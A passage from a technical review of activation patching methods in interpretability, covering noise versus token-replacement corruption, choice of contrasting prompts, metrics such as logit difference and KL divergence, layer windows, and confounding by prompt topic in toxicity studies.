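This split alone doesn't prove a malfunction. If noise has hidden which name occurs twice, name movers that are working normally might also divide their attention. The S-inhibition heads normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name, so Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads' clean activations in both kinds of corrupted run. After replacement, the normalized logit difference rose to 1.04, a full recovery, and the name movers' attention nearly returned to normal. After noise, it reached only 0.49 and the attention did not recover, even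 though the name movers had received the right steering signal. This suggests that the noise was also reaching them by another route. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and it comes from one small model.

Kulumba and colleagues have since directly compared two ways of corrupting the Latin phrase planted in their 8-billion-parameter model. On the same 30 prompts, they corrupted the phrase with noise and with the embeddings of common English words such as "the" and "of". They separately examined ten outputs under noise and found that six were degenerate, consisting of repeated characters, fragments of code or HTML tags.

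Restoring the residual stream at the last token after layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when the prompt was corrupted with noise and 47% when it was corrupted with ordinary words. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points. According to the researchers, the methods differ early on because heads in layers 4 to 7 still have to read the other tokens of the phrase, which noise makes incoherent. They also write that noise inflates recovery in early layers, but at layer 3 it lowered recovery, so noise can also hide an early contribution.

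Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can still produce the right answer. Meng and colleagues also tried uniform noise and noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings, and both lowered the answer's probability enough for tracing. These tests varied the shape of the noise but didn't compare noise with a real word.

### When no matched prompt exists

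Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever possible and noise only when the tokens won't line up. Much recent work follows this advice. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, discards prompt pairs whose token counts differ. For models that process images as well as text, *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) replaces words with similar words and images with closely matched images, because noisy or masked pixels make unnatural pictures.

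Some prompts have no obvious corrupted counterpart. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that suitable pairs may be difficult or impossible to construct for general behaviors, and that each design depends on the researcher's judgment. Researchers therefore still use noise. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) adds it to an analyst's entire presentation inside a prompt, again at three standard deviations and with ten draws. For some prompts the noise hardly changed the output, which left the denominator of the recovery score near zero, so the researchers capped the most extreme 5% of recoveries at each end.

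As a third option, Li and Janson replace the subject's embeddings with a constant vector trained so that the patched run comes as close as possible to the clean answer. In GPT-2 XL, they restored windows of five attention layers at the last token of the prompt. With the trained constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

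The higher peaks are partly a result of the method, since training optimises the constant to make each patch as effective as possible. The low values are harder to attribute to the method, because the middle attention layers restored almost nothing even with the constant optimised this way. The 7.0% under noise may therefore be largely an artefact of the noise.

### Deciding what the altered prompt should change

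Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian translation finds components that respond to the prompt's language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" finds those that respond to the landmark. If the correct answer is the landmark's city for one prompt and its country for the other, patching finds components that respond to which attribute is needed. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes this selectivity as an advantage because patching in values from similar prompts removes the information that varies between them and preserves the processing they share, such as basic grammar.

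Small changes to a prompt can alter more than one property. In the IOI task, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the right name and also moves it from second place in the sentence to first. To trace the name without its position, one can exchange the names throughout, so that the prompt begins "When Mary and John" and ends "Mary gave a book to". The right answer is then "John", still in second place. If a third person gives the book, no name occurs twice, and the contrast traces the repetition itself. (Pairs that differ in some property the researcher did not intend to change raise the problem of confounding.)

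The choice of which token to corrupt can determine which parts of a circuit patching detects. The IOI results above come from corrupting the second "John", and every combination of corruption and metric missed at least two of the three name mover heads, although these heads write the answer. Zhang and Nanda then corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, either with noise or by replacing them with unrelated names. With both methods, the logit difference and KL divergence detected all three name movers but no S-inhibition heads.

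The difference comes from how the circuit works. When only the second name changes, the corrupted prompt still contains both "John" and "Mary", and the main thing missing is the signal about which one to avoid. Restoring a single S-inhibition head can redirect several name movers at once, whereas restoring a single name mover brings back only that head's share of the answer, which may fall below the detection threshold.

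When unrelated names replace the first "John" and "Mary", the corrupted prompt no longer contains "Mary". A restored S-inhibition head can still redirect attention, but not to "Mary". The clean output of a name mover does contain "Mary", so patching it directly raises the model's score for that answer. Each experiment reveals a different stage of the same computation, so running only one would give an incomplete circuit.

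Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, built this kind of control into their data. They wrote 45 short Python programs, each in three versions: one in which the code and its description agree, one that changes the description (for example, from "even" to "odd"), and one that changes the code instead. All versions of a program have the same number of tokens in each of the four models tested. They can therefore trace a misleading description separately from altered code.

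The choice of contrast matters more for some tasks than for others. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports a test in Gemma-2-2B that changed only the comparison prompts. Its method differs from activation patching but also finds components by contrasting two sets of prompts. For one behavior, switching to unrelated web text produced a circuit whose connections barely overlapped with the original's (0.07, where 1 would mean identical), yet the resulting interventions worked about as well. For sycophancy, which was tested with multiple-choice questions, the method found nothing useful when the comparison text lacked that format.

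Evidence from protein models is more reassuring. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares several ways of altering amino-acid sequences and concludes that the choice affects the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it describes. Circuits found with one replacement rule lay largely inside those found with the others. Researchers who compare search methods can avoid the issue by fixing the prompt pairs in advance, as a benchmark described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) does for every example.

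Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the prompt for exploration, because these make it easier to tell what a component tracks. To check a whole proposed circuit, they recommend a wider set of prompts that varies everything the circuit supposedly handles. Paraphrases leave the answer unchanged, so they provide no contrast for locating components, but *CircuitKIT* uses them to test whether a circuit still works after a superficial change.

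### Where probability misleads

Probability is the easiest metric to read, but it can't go below zero, and this can hide components that work against the right answer.

When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", GPT-2 small gave the original correct answer an average probability of only 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. The effects of all heads had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015. To count as detected, a harmful head needed an effect two standard deviations below the mean, or −0.027, which would have meant lowering the probability almost to zero. They therefore missed the negative name mover 11.10, whose effect was −0.022. When they corrupted the prompt with noise instead, the average probability was 0.13, so patches could lower it further, and they detected both negative name movers.

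Replacing all three names with unrelated ones lowered the correct answer's probability to 0.0005. Patching then detected both negative heads when the metric was logit difference, but neither when it was probability.

Probability also distorts the size of effects. Suppose the two names are the only possible answers and a component adds 2 to the logit difference. If the difference starts at −1, the right name's probability rises from 27% to 73%. If the difference starts at −5, the probability rises only from 0.7% to 4.7%. A map of probabilities therefore emphasizes patches that bring the model near the point where its answer flips.

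These choices affect the evidence about where models recall facts. For GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of MLP patches over all layers and compared the last subject token with the middle subject tokens. Under token replacement, the last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. Under noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so by logit difference the middle tokens together had the larger effect. The early site at the last subject token therefore stands out much less when measured by logit difference.

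Dividing by a small probability makes the distortion worse. For arithmetic in GPT-J, a metric that divided the change by the corrupted probability peaked extremely sharply after replacement, mainly because the denominator was tiny.

### Logit difference and its blind spot

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for most localization work. It has no floor at zero, so it can detect harmful components. It also ignores anything that raises both answers equally. If a head adds c to the logit of every name, then

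(logit of "Mary" + c) − (logit of "John" + c) = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

and the head has no effect on the metric. Probability would give it credit. Suppose "Mary" and "John" each have a probability of 10% and all other words share 80%. Adding 2 to both names' logits raises "Mary" to 32%, although the model has learned nothing about which name is right.

Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer the logit difference, partly because components add their outputs to the residual stream and the metric is roughly linear in that sum. But they warn that it can give false positives, since a patch can raise the difference by suppressing the wrong answer without helping the right one.

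For example, suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that damages the network so that it gives both names the same logit will bring the difference to 0. Normalized recovery is then (0 − (−4))/(4 − (−4)) = 0.5, even though the patch restored nothing. Recording the log probability of each name separately can reveal this problem. If the correct name's log probability has not risen, the recovery is suspect.

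The logit difference also needs a specific wrong answer. A replacement prompt supplies one, but noise does not, so Zhang and Nanda borrowed the wrong answer from the matching replacement prompt. Answers of several tokens need a further adjustment, because two numbers can begin with the same token. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) handles this by adding up the log probabilities of all the tokens in each answer:

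S(a) = log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log P(a_T | a₁, …, a_(T−1))

The metric is then S(right answer) − S(wrong answer), and the usual formula for normalized recovery applies.

### KL divergence and other metrics

KL divergence compares entire output distributions, so it doesn't require a chosen wrong answer. Write P for the clean run's distribution and Q for another run's. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · log(P(w)/Q(w))

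where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The patching effect is the divergence of the corrupted run from the clean run minus that of the patched run. A positive effect means that the patch brought the output closer to the clean one.

KL divergence, which measures how far a patch moves the entire output distribution, suits models that rarely give the correct answer. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with four parallel residual streams and found that it passed a knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. They used replacement prompts and measured the effect of each patch with KL divergence. The metric shows where a patch affects the output, but not whether the patch helps the model state a fact. It also counts changes in the probabilities of words unrelated to the task.

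Heimersheim and Nanda describe two further options, log probability and accuracy. The log probability of the right answer avoids some of the distortion of plain probability, but it barely changes once the model is nearly certain, and it can't distinguish a component that favors "Mary" from one that favors names in general. Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer flips, so it can miss a component that helps substantially and give all the credit to a smaller one that happens to flip the answer. It is better for a final check that a proposed circuit performs the task. Because calculating another metric takes little compute compared with running the model, they advise recording several and investigating where they disagree.

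### One layer or a window of layers

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large units, such as the residual stream at each layer and token, and then moving to individual heads, MLP layers or neurons. Patching the residual stream shows where relevant information is present, and patching the smaller units helps show which parts produced it.

When restoring a single layer has little effect, researchers often restore a window of adjacent layers and move the window through the network. Meng and colleagues used a window of ten layers, and Sharma and colleagues used the same width in Mamba. Each point on the resulting map shows the joint effect of all the layers in a window, even though the map looks like one of single layers.

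To test how much the grouping contributes, Zhang and Nanda patched each MLP layer in GPT-2 XL separately, added up the effects within each window, and compared these sums with the effects of patching the same layers together. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the original settings of causal tracing, the peak effect of joint patching was 1.40 times the highest sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The peak for single layers was weak with every corruption and metric they used.

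They suggest two reasons for the gap. When only one layer is patched, later layers still compute from a partly corrupted residual stream, whereas patching a window replaces the corrupted output of every layer in it. The layers may also do a job together that none can do alone.

Using probability as the metric can produce part of the gap. Suppose that patching either of two layers adds 2 to a logit difference that starts at −5, and patching both adds 4, so the layers don't interact. Patching either one raises the probability by about 4 points, but patching both raises it by 26 points, more than three times the sum of the separate effects. This can't be the full explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found a joint peak at least 20% higher across their metrics, including the logit difference.

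A strong effect for a five-layer window centred on layer 15 means that restoring layers 13 to 17 together helps. It doesn't show that layer 15 is responsible or that all five layers contribute. Even if only layer 15 mattered, every five-layer window containing it would have an effect, so the map would show a band from layer 13 to layer 17. Part of the width of any band therefore comes from the width of the window.

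The need for a window may also depend on the corruption. Li and Janson used their trained constant instead of noise and found that attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% of the lost probability at the last token when patched alone. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* uses both single layers and windows of two and four layers.

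### Choices and defaults

| Choice | Default | When to do something else |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Replace the key word with a similar one of the same token length | Use noise if no matched prompt exists; read the model's corrupted outputs and repeat a few patches with another corruption |
| Token to alter | Change one property at a time, then try other tokens | Vary all relevant tokens when checking a complete circuit |
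| Metric | Logit difference, with the log probability of each answer recorded separately | Use KL divergence if the model rarely knows the answer; add up log probabilities for answers of several tokens |
| Unit | Residual stream first, then single layers and heads | Use a window if single layers have little effect; state its width and report the single-layer results too |

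## When a property of the prompts drives both input and outcome

Language models give more toxic replies on some topics than on others. A neuron that responds to a topic with more toxic replies will therefore tend to be more active when the reply is toxic, even if the neuron has no influence on toxicity. Topic is a confounder because it affects both the neuron's activity and the reply.

Activation patching rules out this kind of confounding for a single pair of prompts, because the prompt stays the same while the activation changes. But researchers usually want to claim that a component is responsible for a behavior across many prompts, or that it tracks one particular property that differs between two prompts. Either claim can be wrong if another property tends to occur with the one under study.

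### A neuron that predicts toxicity without causing it

Suppose a researcher gives a model 500 prompts about politics and 500 about cooking. The model replies toxically to 10% of the politics prompts and 2% of the cooking prompts. One neuron is active on 90% of the politics prompts and 10% of the cooking prompts, but has no influence on toxicity. Within each topic, replies are therefore equally likely to be toxic whether or not the neuron is active.

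| Prompts | Toxic replies when the neuron is active | Toxic replies when it is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 45 of 450 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Cooking | 1 of 50 (2%) | 9 of 450 (2%) |
| All | 46 of 500 (9.2%) | 14 of 500 (2.8%) |

Across all the prompts, toxic replies are more than three times as common when the neuron is active, but the whole gap of 6.4 percentage points comes from the topic.

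Some methods for finding "toxic neurons" rely on this kind of association. *SGM* (2025), a method for reducing toxicity in models that process both images and text, scores each neuron by its AUROC, the probability that its activation is higher on a random toxic example than on a random non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance. If a neuron's score exceeds a threshold, SGM multiplies its activation by 2(1 − AUROC).

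The neuron in the example is active on 46 of the 60 prompts with toxic replies and on 454 of the other 940, which gives an AUROC of 0.64. With a threshold below 0.64, the method would reduce the neuron's activation by 28% without changing toxicity. The neurons that *SGM* selects may still matter in practice, but the score alone can't rule out topic as the explanation.

Patching gives the right answer for this neuron. Take a politics prompt on which it is active, replace its activation with the value from a cooking prompt on which it is inactive, and let the later layers recompute. By assumption, nothing in those layers uses the neuron in a way that affects toxicity, so the probability of a toxic reply does not change. Over all 1,000 prompts, the expected rate is 6% with the neuron forced on and 6% with it forced off, and the patching effect is zero. (If the model samples its replies at random,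 the researcher should compare probabilities or average over many samples, since two replies to the same prompt can differ by chance.)

In a causal graph, arrows run from topic to the neuron and from topic to toxicity. These form a back-door path, a connection between the supposed cause and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the supposed cause. Patching removes the arrow from topic to the neuron, because the neuron's value no longer depends on the prompt. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with refusals. Even when a layer's activations accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request, earlier layers may encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

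### A real effect that belongs to the topic

Now suppose the neuron encodes the topic and later layers use it. When the neuron's value indicates politics, the model writes in the combative tone of much political writing. Patching the neuron's politics value into the cooking prompts then raises toxicity from 2% to, say, 6%, which is half the gap between the topics.

Changing the neuron changed the replies, so this effect is real. But it doesn't show that the neuron detects or produces toxicity, because the neuron is just as active in a courteous discussion of tax policy. Suppressing the neuron would reduce toxicity partly by making the model worse at recognizing that a prompt is about politics.

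If a researcher picks one set of prompts that draw toxic replies and another that draw harmless ones, the sets will also differ in topic, and a patch between them carries over both differences. Using the logit difference doesn't solve this, because the topic makes one kind of reply more likely than the other.

The same problem occurs in steering, a related technique that changes a model's behavior by adding a fixed direction to its activations. Researchers often compute the direction by contrasting two sets of prompts, so any unintended difference between the sets becomes part of it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation. When the prompts for "young" mostly described women and those for "old" mostly described men, the direction changed the person's gender as well as their age.

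The confound is harder to spot in an example from logical reasoning. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines models that must decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On items where the right answer was "contradiction", success almost always coincided with outputting "contradiction" and failure with outputting "entailment". Contrasting successes with failures should therefore give a direction that mostly represents a preference for one label over the other. Adding this direction could improve the score on these items without improving the model's reasoning. Patching activations from a successful run into a failed one could do the same.

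Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns from those changes cannot recover either one separately. More data of the same kind does not help, so the researcher needs some prompts in which one changes and the other stays the same.

### Back-door adjustment and why text makes it difficult

Statisticians who can't intervene have a standard way to remove confounding. They compare cases that share the same value of the confounder and then average over its values. For a neuron N, an outcome Y and a topic X, the formula is

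P(Y | do(N = n)) = Σₓ P(Y | N = n, X = x) · P(X = x)

where "do" means that someone sets N by force. In the example, half of the prompts are about each topic, so the formula gives 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%, both for the active neuron and for the inactive one. This matches the result of patching.

Weighting is another way to make the same adjustment. Each prompt gets the weight P(n)/P(n | x), the overall frequency of its neuron state divided by that state's frequency within the prompt's topic. The 450 politics prompts with an active neuron each get 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the 50 with an inactive neuron each get 0.5/0.1, or 5. For cooking, the weights are reversed. After weighting, politics and cooking each make up half of the active group and half of the inactive group, and the toxicity rate is 6% in both groups.

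*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) gives two conditions for such an adjustment. Unconfoundedness requires the adjustment variables to capture all common causes of the treatment and the outcome. Overlap, also known as positivity, requires every value of the treatment to be possible at every value of those variables. If the neuron were active on every politics prompt, there would be no politics prompts with it inactive for comparison, and calculating the weight for that case would mean dividing by zero. Even in the example above, the adjusted estimate depends heavily on the 50 politics prompts that each count five times.

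With text, adjusting for every confounder tends to violate overlap. Gui and Veitch use the example of whether polite emails get faster responses. An email's topic may affect both its tone and the response time, and nobody knows in advance which other aspects of the text matter, so adjusting for the entire text seems safest. That leaves no overlap, because the text determines whether the email is polite, and no two emails have identical text and different tones.

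They train a language model to predict each email's response time twice, once as if the email were polite and once as if it were rude, and then adjust only for these two predictions. The predictions keep information relevant to the outcome without the information that only reveals the tone. In their tests, this method had less bias than an estimate based directly on the predicted outcomes. It still requires that the rest of the email not reveal its tone.

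Irrelevant words can cause a similar problem. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) explains that even when the true confounders leave either treatment possible, a model fitted to the full text can estimate treatment probabilities close to 0 or 1 because it also picks up redundant words. The paper proposes selecting a small part of the text that contains the confounding information.

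Activations raise the same difficulty. The full prompt contains every common cause of a neuron's activity and the model's reply, so adjusting for it would remove all confounding. But at any token of a given prompt, the neuron takes only one value, and there is nothing to compare it with. Patching supplies the missing case by running the politics prompt with the neuron switched off. (The network may never reach that state by itself, which is a separate problem.)

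### An attempt to adjust for topic

In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (2024), Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues applied this kind of adjustment to the search for parts of a model responsible for toxicity. They argue that existing methods, including activation patching, fail to remove the influence of confounders such as conversation topic.

Their causal graph has four variables: the topic x, the question q, the activation n of one unit, and the harmfulness y of the reply. Arrows run from the question to the activation and from the activation to the reply. A direct arrow from the question to the reply represents every route that avoids the unit. They then add arrows from the topic to both the question and the reply.

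The quantity they want is the natural indirect effect of changing question q to another question, q′. Patching would measure this by running the model on q and inserting the activation from q′. Fotouhi and colleagues instead estimate it from ordinary runs by reweighting replies that the model has already given. With f for a probability density, their weight for a reply to question q can be rearranged as

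weight = [f(q′ | n, x) / f(q | n, x)] · [f(q) / f(q′ | x)]

The left-hand factor compares how likely the two questions are, given the activation and the topic. It gives a reply more weight if its activation looks as though it came from q′, so that such replies can be used in place of patched runs. The right-hand factor corrects for how common q is overall and how common q′ is within the topic. Suppose q′ is three times as likely as q given the activation and topic, q makes up 2% of all questions, and q′ makes up 4% of those on the topic. The weight is then 3 × 0.02/0.04 = 1.5.

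The vectors for questions and activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and estimating their densities directly produces extreme weights. Fotouhi and colleagues therefore use entropy balancing, which finds all the weights π together:

minimize Σ πᵢ log πᵢ, subject to Gπ = 0, Σ πᵢ = 1 and πᵢ ≥ 0

The matrix G contains the features to balance. The condition Gπ = 0 makes the question and the confounder uncorrelated in the weighted data, and the minimization keeps the weights as even as that condition allows. The problem is solved once with the topic alone and once with the topic and the activation together. To further limit the effect of extreme values, the highest and lowest 5% of the terms are capped before averaging.

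They tested two models, Bloomz (1.7 billion parameters) and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion), on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of text openings for models to complete. GPT-4 labeled 7.5% of Bloomz's replies and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. To define topics, they used an algorithm to sort the prompts into three clusters. The toxicity rates in the clusters were 8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5% for Bloomz, and 5.9%, 4.8% and 5.0% for Phi-3-mini.

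They then estimated the indirect effect of each MLP layer with and without the adjustment for topic. The adjustment made the curve of effects across layers less steep, especially for Bloomz. They conclude that more layers contribute to toxic replies, so toxicity is less localized than it appears without the adjustment. They describe the experiments as preliminary. The paper dates from December 2024, and no replication or published reply seems to have followed.

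### Does the result count against patching?

Several objections follow from the method as the paper describes it, although nobody seems to have published them. The most important is that it isn't clear what the arrow from topic to reply represents. A language model receives only the prompt, so once the prompt is fixed, the topic has no separate way to influence the reply.

The arrow might represent information that the researchers lose when they convert the prompt into a short vector. It might represent bias in the labels, if GPT-4 is more likely to label political replies toxic. Or it might represent processing of the topic elsewhere in the network, which would bypass the unit and so not be a confounder. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and adjusting for three clusters doesn't distinguish them. The clusters also come from the prompts, so the prompt determines the topic in the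 experiment, whereas the topic determines the prompt in the graph.

The comparison also provides little evidence about patching, because the estimator only reweights recorded activations and never replaces one. The baseline is the same estimator without the topic, so the experiment shows that adjusting for topic changes an estimate from recorded activations, not that patching would have given a different answer from the adjusted estimate. In the example of politics and cooking, patching gave the right answer without any adjustment.

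Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge a problem with positivity. Their formula requires every question to be possible given any activation and topic, but the question determines the activation. They try to fix this by compressing the vectors for questions and activations to 25 numbers each, which makes different questions more likely to produce similar activations. But compression can't restore the missing comparisons, and it may discard the details that distinguish a hostile question from a civil one.

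The clusters add to the problem because the method compares each toxic reply with 200 randomly chosen questions, many of which will belong to other clusters. Since the clusters don't overlap, those questions have probability zero given the first question's topic. Entropy balancing only has to balance averages, so it can still return finite weights, and the result may not show that the condition fails.

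Another possible problem is that Fotouhi and colleagues recorded activations while the models were generating their replies. If these include activations at words the model had already generated, a layer may be active because the reply has become toxic, in which case the causal direction in the graph is wrong. Patching an activation at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins, would avoid this problem.

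The clusters also don't differ much in toxicity. In the earlier example, a gap of 8 points between topics produced a misleading gap of 6.4 points for the neuron. For Bloomz, the largest gap between clusters is 2.1 points, so with two clusters of equal size and an equally topic-sensitive neuron, the misleading gap would be about 1.7 points. For Phi-3-mini, it would be about 0.9 points. Narrower topics within a cluster might differ more, and adjusting for only three clusters can't account for those differences.

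A flatter curve may not mean that toxicity is more spread out across layers. Suppose three layers have effects of 8, 4 and 2, and the adjustment halves them to 4, 2 and 1. The curve is flatter, but the most important layer still accounts for 57% of the total effect. To show that toxicity is less localized, one would have to compare the layers' shares of the total.

Switching off the identified layers would have been a more direct test, but Fotouhi and colleagues leave this for future work. Their warning is justified for methods that select neurons by association, but their experiment is only weak evidence about where toxicity arises.

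Their conclusion may still be right. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) reports that toxicity is hard to localize and that the pattern varies with architecture, layer and component type. Editing MLP layers reduced toxicity by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and by 5.6 in Llama-3.2-3B. Editing attention alone sometimes raised it, by 4.6 and 3.6 points. These edits changed the models' output, so they are better evidence of an effect than reweighting is. But they don't show whether the edited parts handle toxicity itself or something that accompanies it.

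### Choosing prompts that separate the properties

Patching researchers can write their own prompts, so they can often remove a confounder when they design the experiment. The simplest way is to match each pair of prompts on the unwanted property. To study hostility, for example, they can pair a hostile question about taxes with a civil question about taxes. The patch then can't carry over a difference in topic because there isn't one. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes the same approach for grammar, where "The manager" and "The managers" differ only in number and so take "is" and "are".

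One matched contrast may still leave an alternative explanation, so it helps to vary each property separately. In the toxicity example, four contrasts would distinguish a neuron that carries topic from one that carries hostility. The table shows the patching results to expect if each neuron carries only one of these properties and the model uses that property.

| Prompts to patch between | What differs | Topic neuron | Hostility neuron |
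|---|---|---|---|
| Civil politics and civil cooking | Topic | Effect | No effect |
| Hostile politics and civil politics | Hostility | No effect | Effect |
| Hostile cooking and civil cooking | Hostility | No effect | Effect |
| Hostile politics and civil cooking | Both | Effect | Effect |

A researcher who runs only the contrast between hostile politics and civil cooking can't tell the two neurons apart. Running both hostility contrasts also helps, because a neuron that responds to hostility only in political prompts will have an effect in only one of them. Heimersheim and Nanda advise considering every way a task's prompts can vary and, if necessary, using several sets of corrupted prompts.

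When a researcher can't make the prompts differ in only one respect, they can sometimes balance the other differences across pairs. In the image example, half of the "old" prompts and half of the "young" prompts could describe women, and the rest men. Gender would then no longer vary with age, so its effect should roughly cancel in the average. For its reasoning task, *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* similarly suggests including equal numbers of each label among the successes and the failures. It also suggests swapping the labels in the template, so that the same logical relation calls for a different word.

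Balancing works well for a steering direction because the direction is an average. A patch uses one pair of prompts at a time, so each result still reflects differences in both hostility and topic, and balancing improves only the average effect over many pairs. Matched pairs avoid this problem. If hostility has a larger effect in politics than in cooking, the average also depends on how many pairs come from each topic, which can be avoided by reporting the topics separately.

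Another control changes where the patched activation comes from. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) uses prompts that define a word in a way that competes with its usual meaning, then patches in activations from a neutral prompt to test which ones restore the intended answer. The two prompts differ at two positions, the defined word and the final query. At a third position, the word that the definition points to, both prompts have the same token.

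Patching all three positions recovered nearly all of the gap between the neutral prompt and the conflicting one. But early in the network, patching the two positions where the prompts differ nearly replaces the input itself, so it carries over every difference between the prompts. To test the third position, the researchers kept the other two patches and used an activation from an unrelated item at the third. If this patch works just as well, its effect must come from something the items share, such as the format of the neutral prompts, rather than the particular word.

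Controls of this kind require the researcher to think of the confounder first, and Mueller gives an example of one that is easy to overlook. He traced how Pythia 70M, a small language model, computes a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "4" after "1, 2, 3". The resulting circuit included plausible parts, such as detectors for lists of numbers, but also features that respond to numbers inside citations. Mueller suggests that the citation features may reflect the test data, which contained many such citations, rather than how the model continues sequences in general. He recommends finding a circuit with more diverse data and then testing it on separate data that differ in controlled ways.

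### When correct answers have different origins

A set of prompts can look uniform because the model answers them all correctly, even though it reaches the answers in different ways. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has memorized a fact about the author or because the name looks Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) tested whether causal traces differ between such cases.

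They first looked at 1,209 statements from Meng and colleagues' dataset that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They judged that the model probably relied on a heuristic for 510 of them. For 365, the subject was so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorized the fact. A trace averaged over these statements may therefore reflect more than one process.

They then built new sets of prompts for four cases:

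- Exact recall: the model gives a correct answer about a well-known subject, gives it consistently when the question is reworded, and has no obvious heuristic to rely on.
- Heuristic: the model answers consistently about an invented person, so it can't have memorized the answer and must be using cues such as the form of the name.
- Guesswork: the model gives the right kind of answer, such as a city, but the answer changes when the question is reworded.
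- Generic text: the prompt comes from an ordinary sentence whose next word isn't a fact.

They traced 1,000 prompts of each type in GPT-2 XL. Only exact recall produced the pattern Meng and colleagues had found, a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name. For guesswork and generic text, the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most. For heuristics, no position stood out. Results from the Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters supported the same conclusions.

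The researchers then pooled 330 prompts for exact recall, 340 for heuristics and 330 for guesswork. The average trace again peaked in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, even though 67% of the prompts did not show that pattern on their own. The researchers suggest that exact recall may dominate the average because the model is usually more confident on those prompts.

Each trace measures a real effect of restoring an activation, so confounding has not produced a spurious effect here. However, a reader may wrongly take the average effect to describe a typical prompt. For example, if restoring a layer recovers 30% of the lost probability in a third of the prompts and 3% in the rest, the average is 12%, which is far from the value for either group. As with confounding, the remedy is to divide the prompts by the property that might matter and report each group separately.

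Dividing the prompts can introduce new differences between the groups. Saynova and colleagues used invented people for the heuristic cases and well-known subjects for exact recall, so the groups differ in familiarity and kind of subject, not just in how the model finds the answer. The exact recall set for GPT-2 XL also covers only 191 distinct facts, so many of its prompts are rewordings of one another. The researchers report that some questionable examples passed their filters and that the traces also depend on the probability the model gives its answer. A further comparison of prompts with similar probabilities would help show how much of the difference between the groups' traces comes from confidence.

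The differences are still large enough to be useful. The researchers trained a small classifier to identify the case from the traces at three token positions. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Stating what the contrast assumes

Papers rarely make these assumptions easy to find. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked 30 interpretability papers for a section stating the conditions under which their causal claims hold, and found none. The coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so some of the papers may discuss their assumptions in the main text. A separate check of ten papers included the main text and found that six partly discussed their assumptions and four did not state them explicitly.

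Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching: that the chosen components account for all the causal routes, that patching doesn't activate routes that are normally dormant, and that the metric reflects the property of interest. The list doesn't cover the prompts. Researchers who claim that a component handles hostility also assume that the clean and corrupted prompts differ in hostility and in nothing else that affects the output. They can make that assumption testable by publishing the prompt pairs, listing the properties they held constant, and reporting the effect separately for each topic or type of prompt.

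## What the measured effect contains besides the component

Matching the prompts can remove a confounder, but even when they match perfectly, a patching effect may not be due to the patched component alone. The input also reaches the output by other routes, and later layers combine the information from all of them.

A component's bypass is the set of routes around it. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the other heads in its layer and the residual stream that runs past the head. The head adds its output to what the bypass carries, and later layers compute from the sum.

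Suppose M is the component's output, B is what the bypass delivers, and a later layer computes (M + B)². Both M and B are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so the corrupted run gives 0. Making only M or only B clean gives 1, but making both clean gives (1 + 1)² = 4. Two of the four units appear only when M and B change together, and there is no obvious way to divide those two between M and B.

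If the later layer had only multiplied the sum by a constant, M would have contributed the same amount whatever B was. But real transformers contain many nonlinear steps, including softmax, the neurons in MLP layers and the normalization before each layer.

### Path-specific effects and the recanting witness

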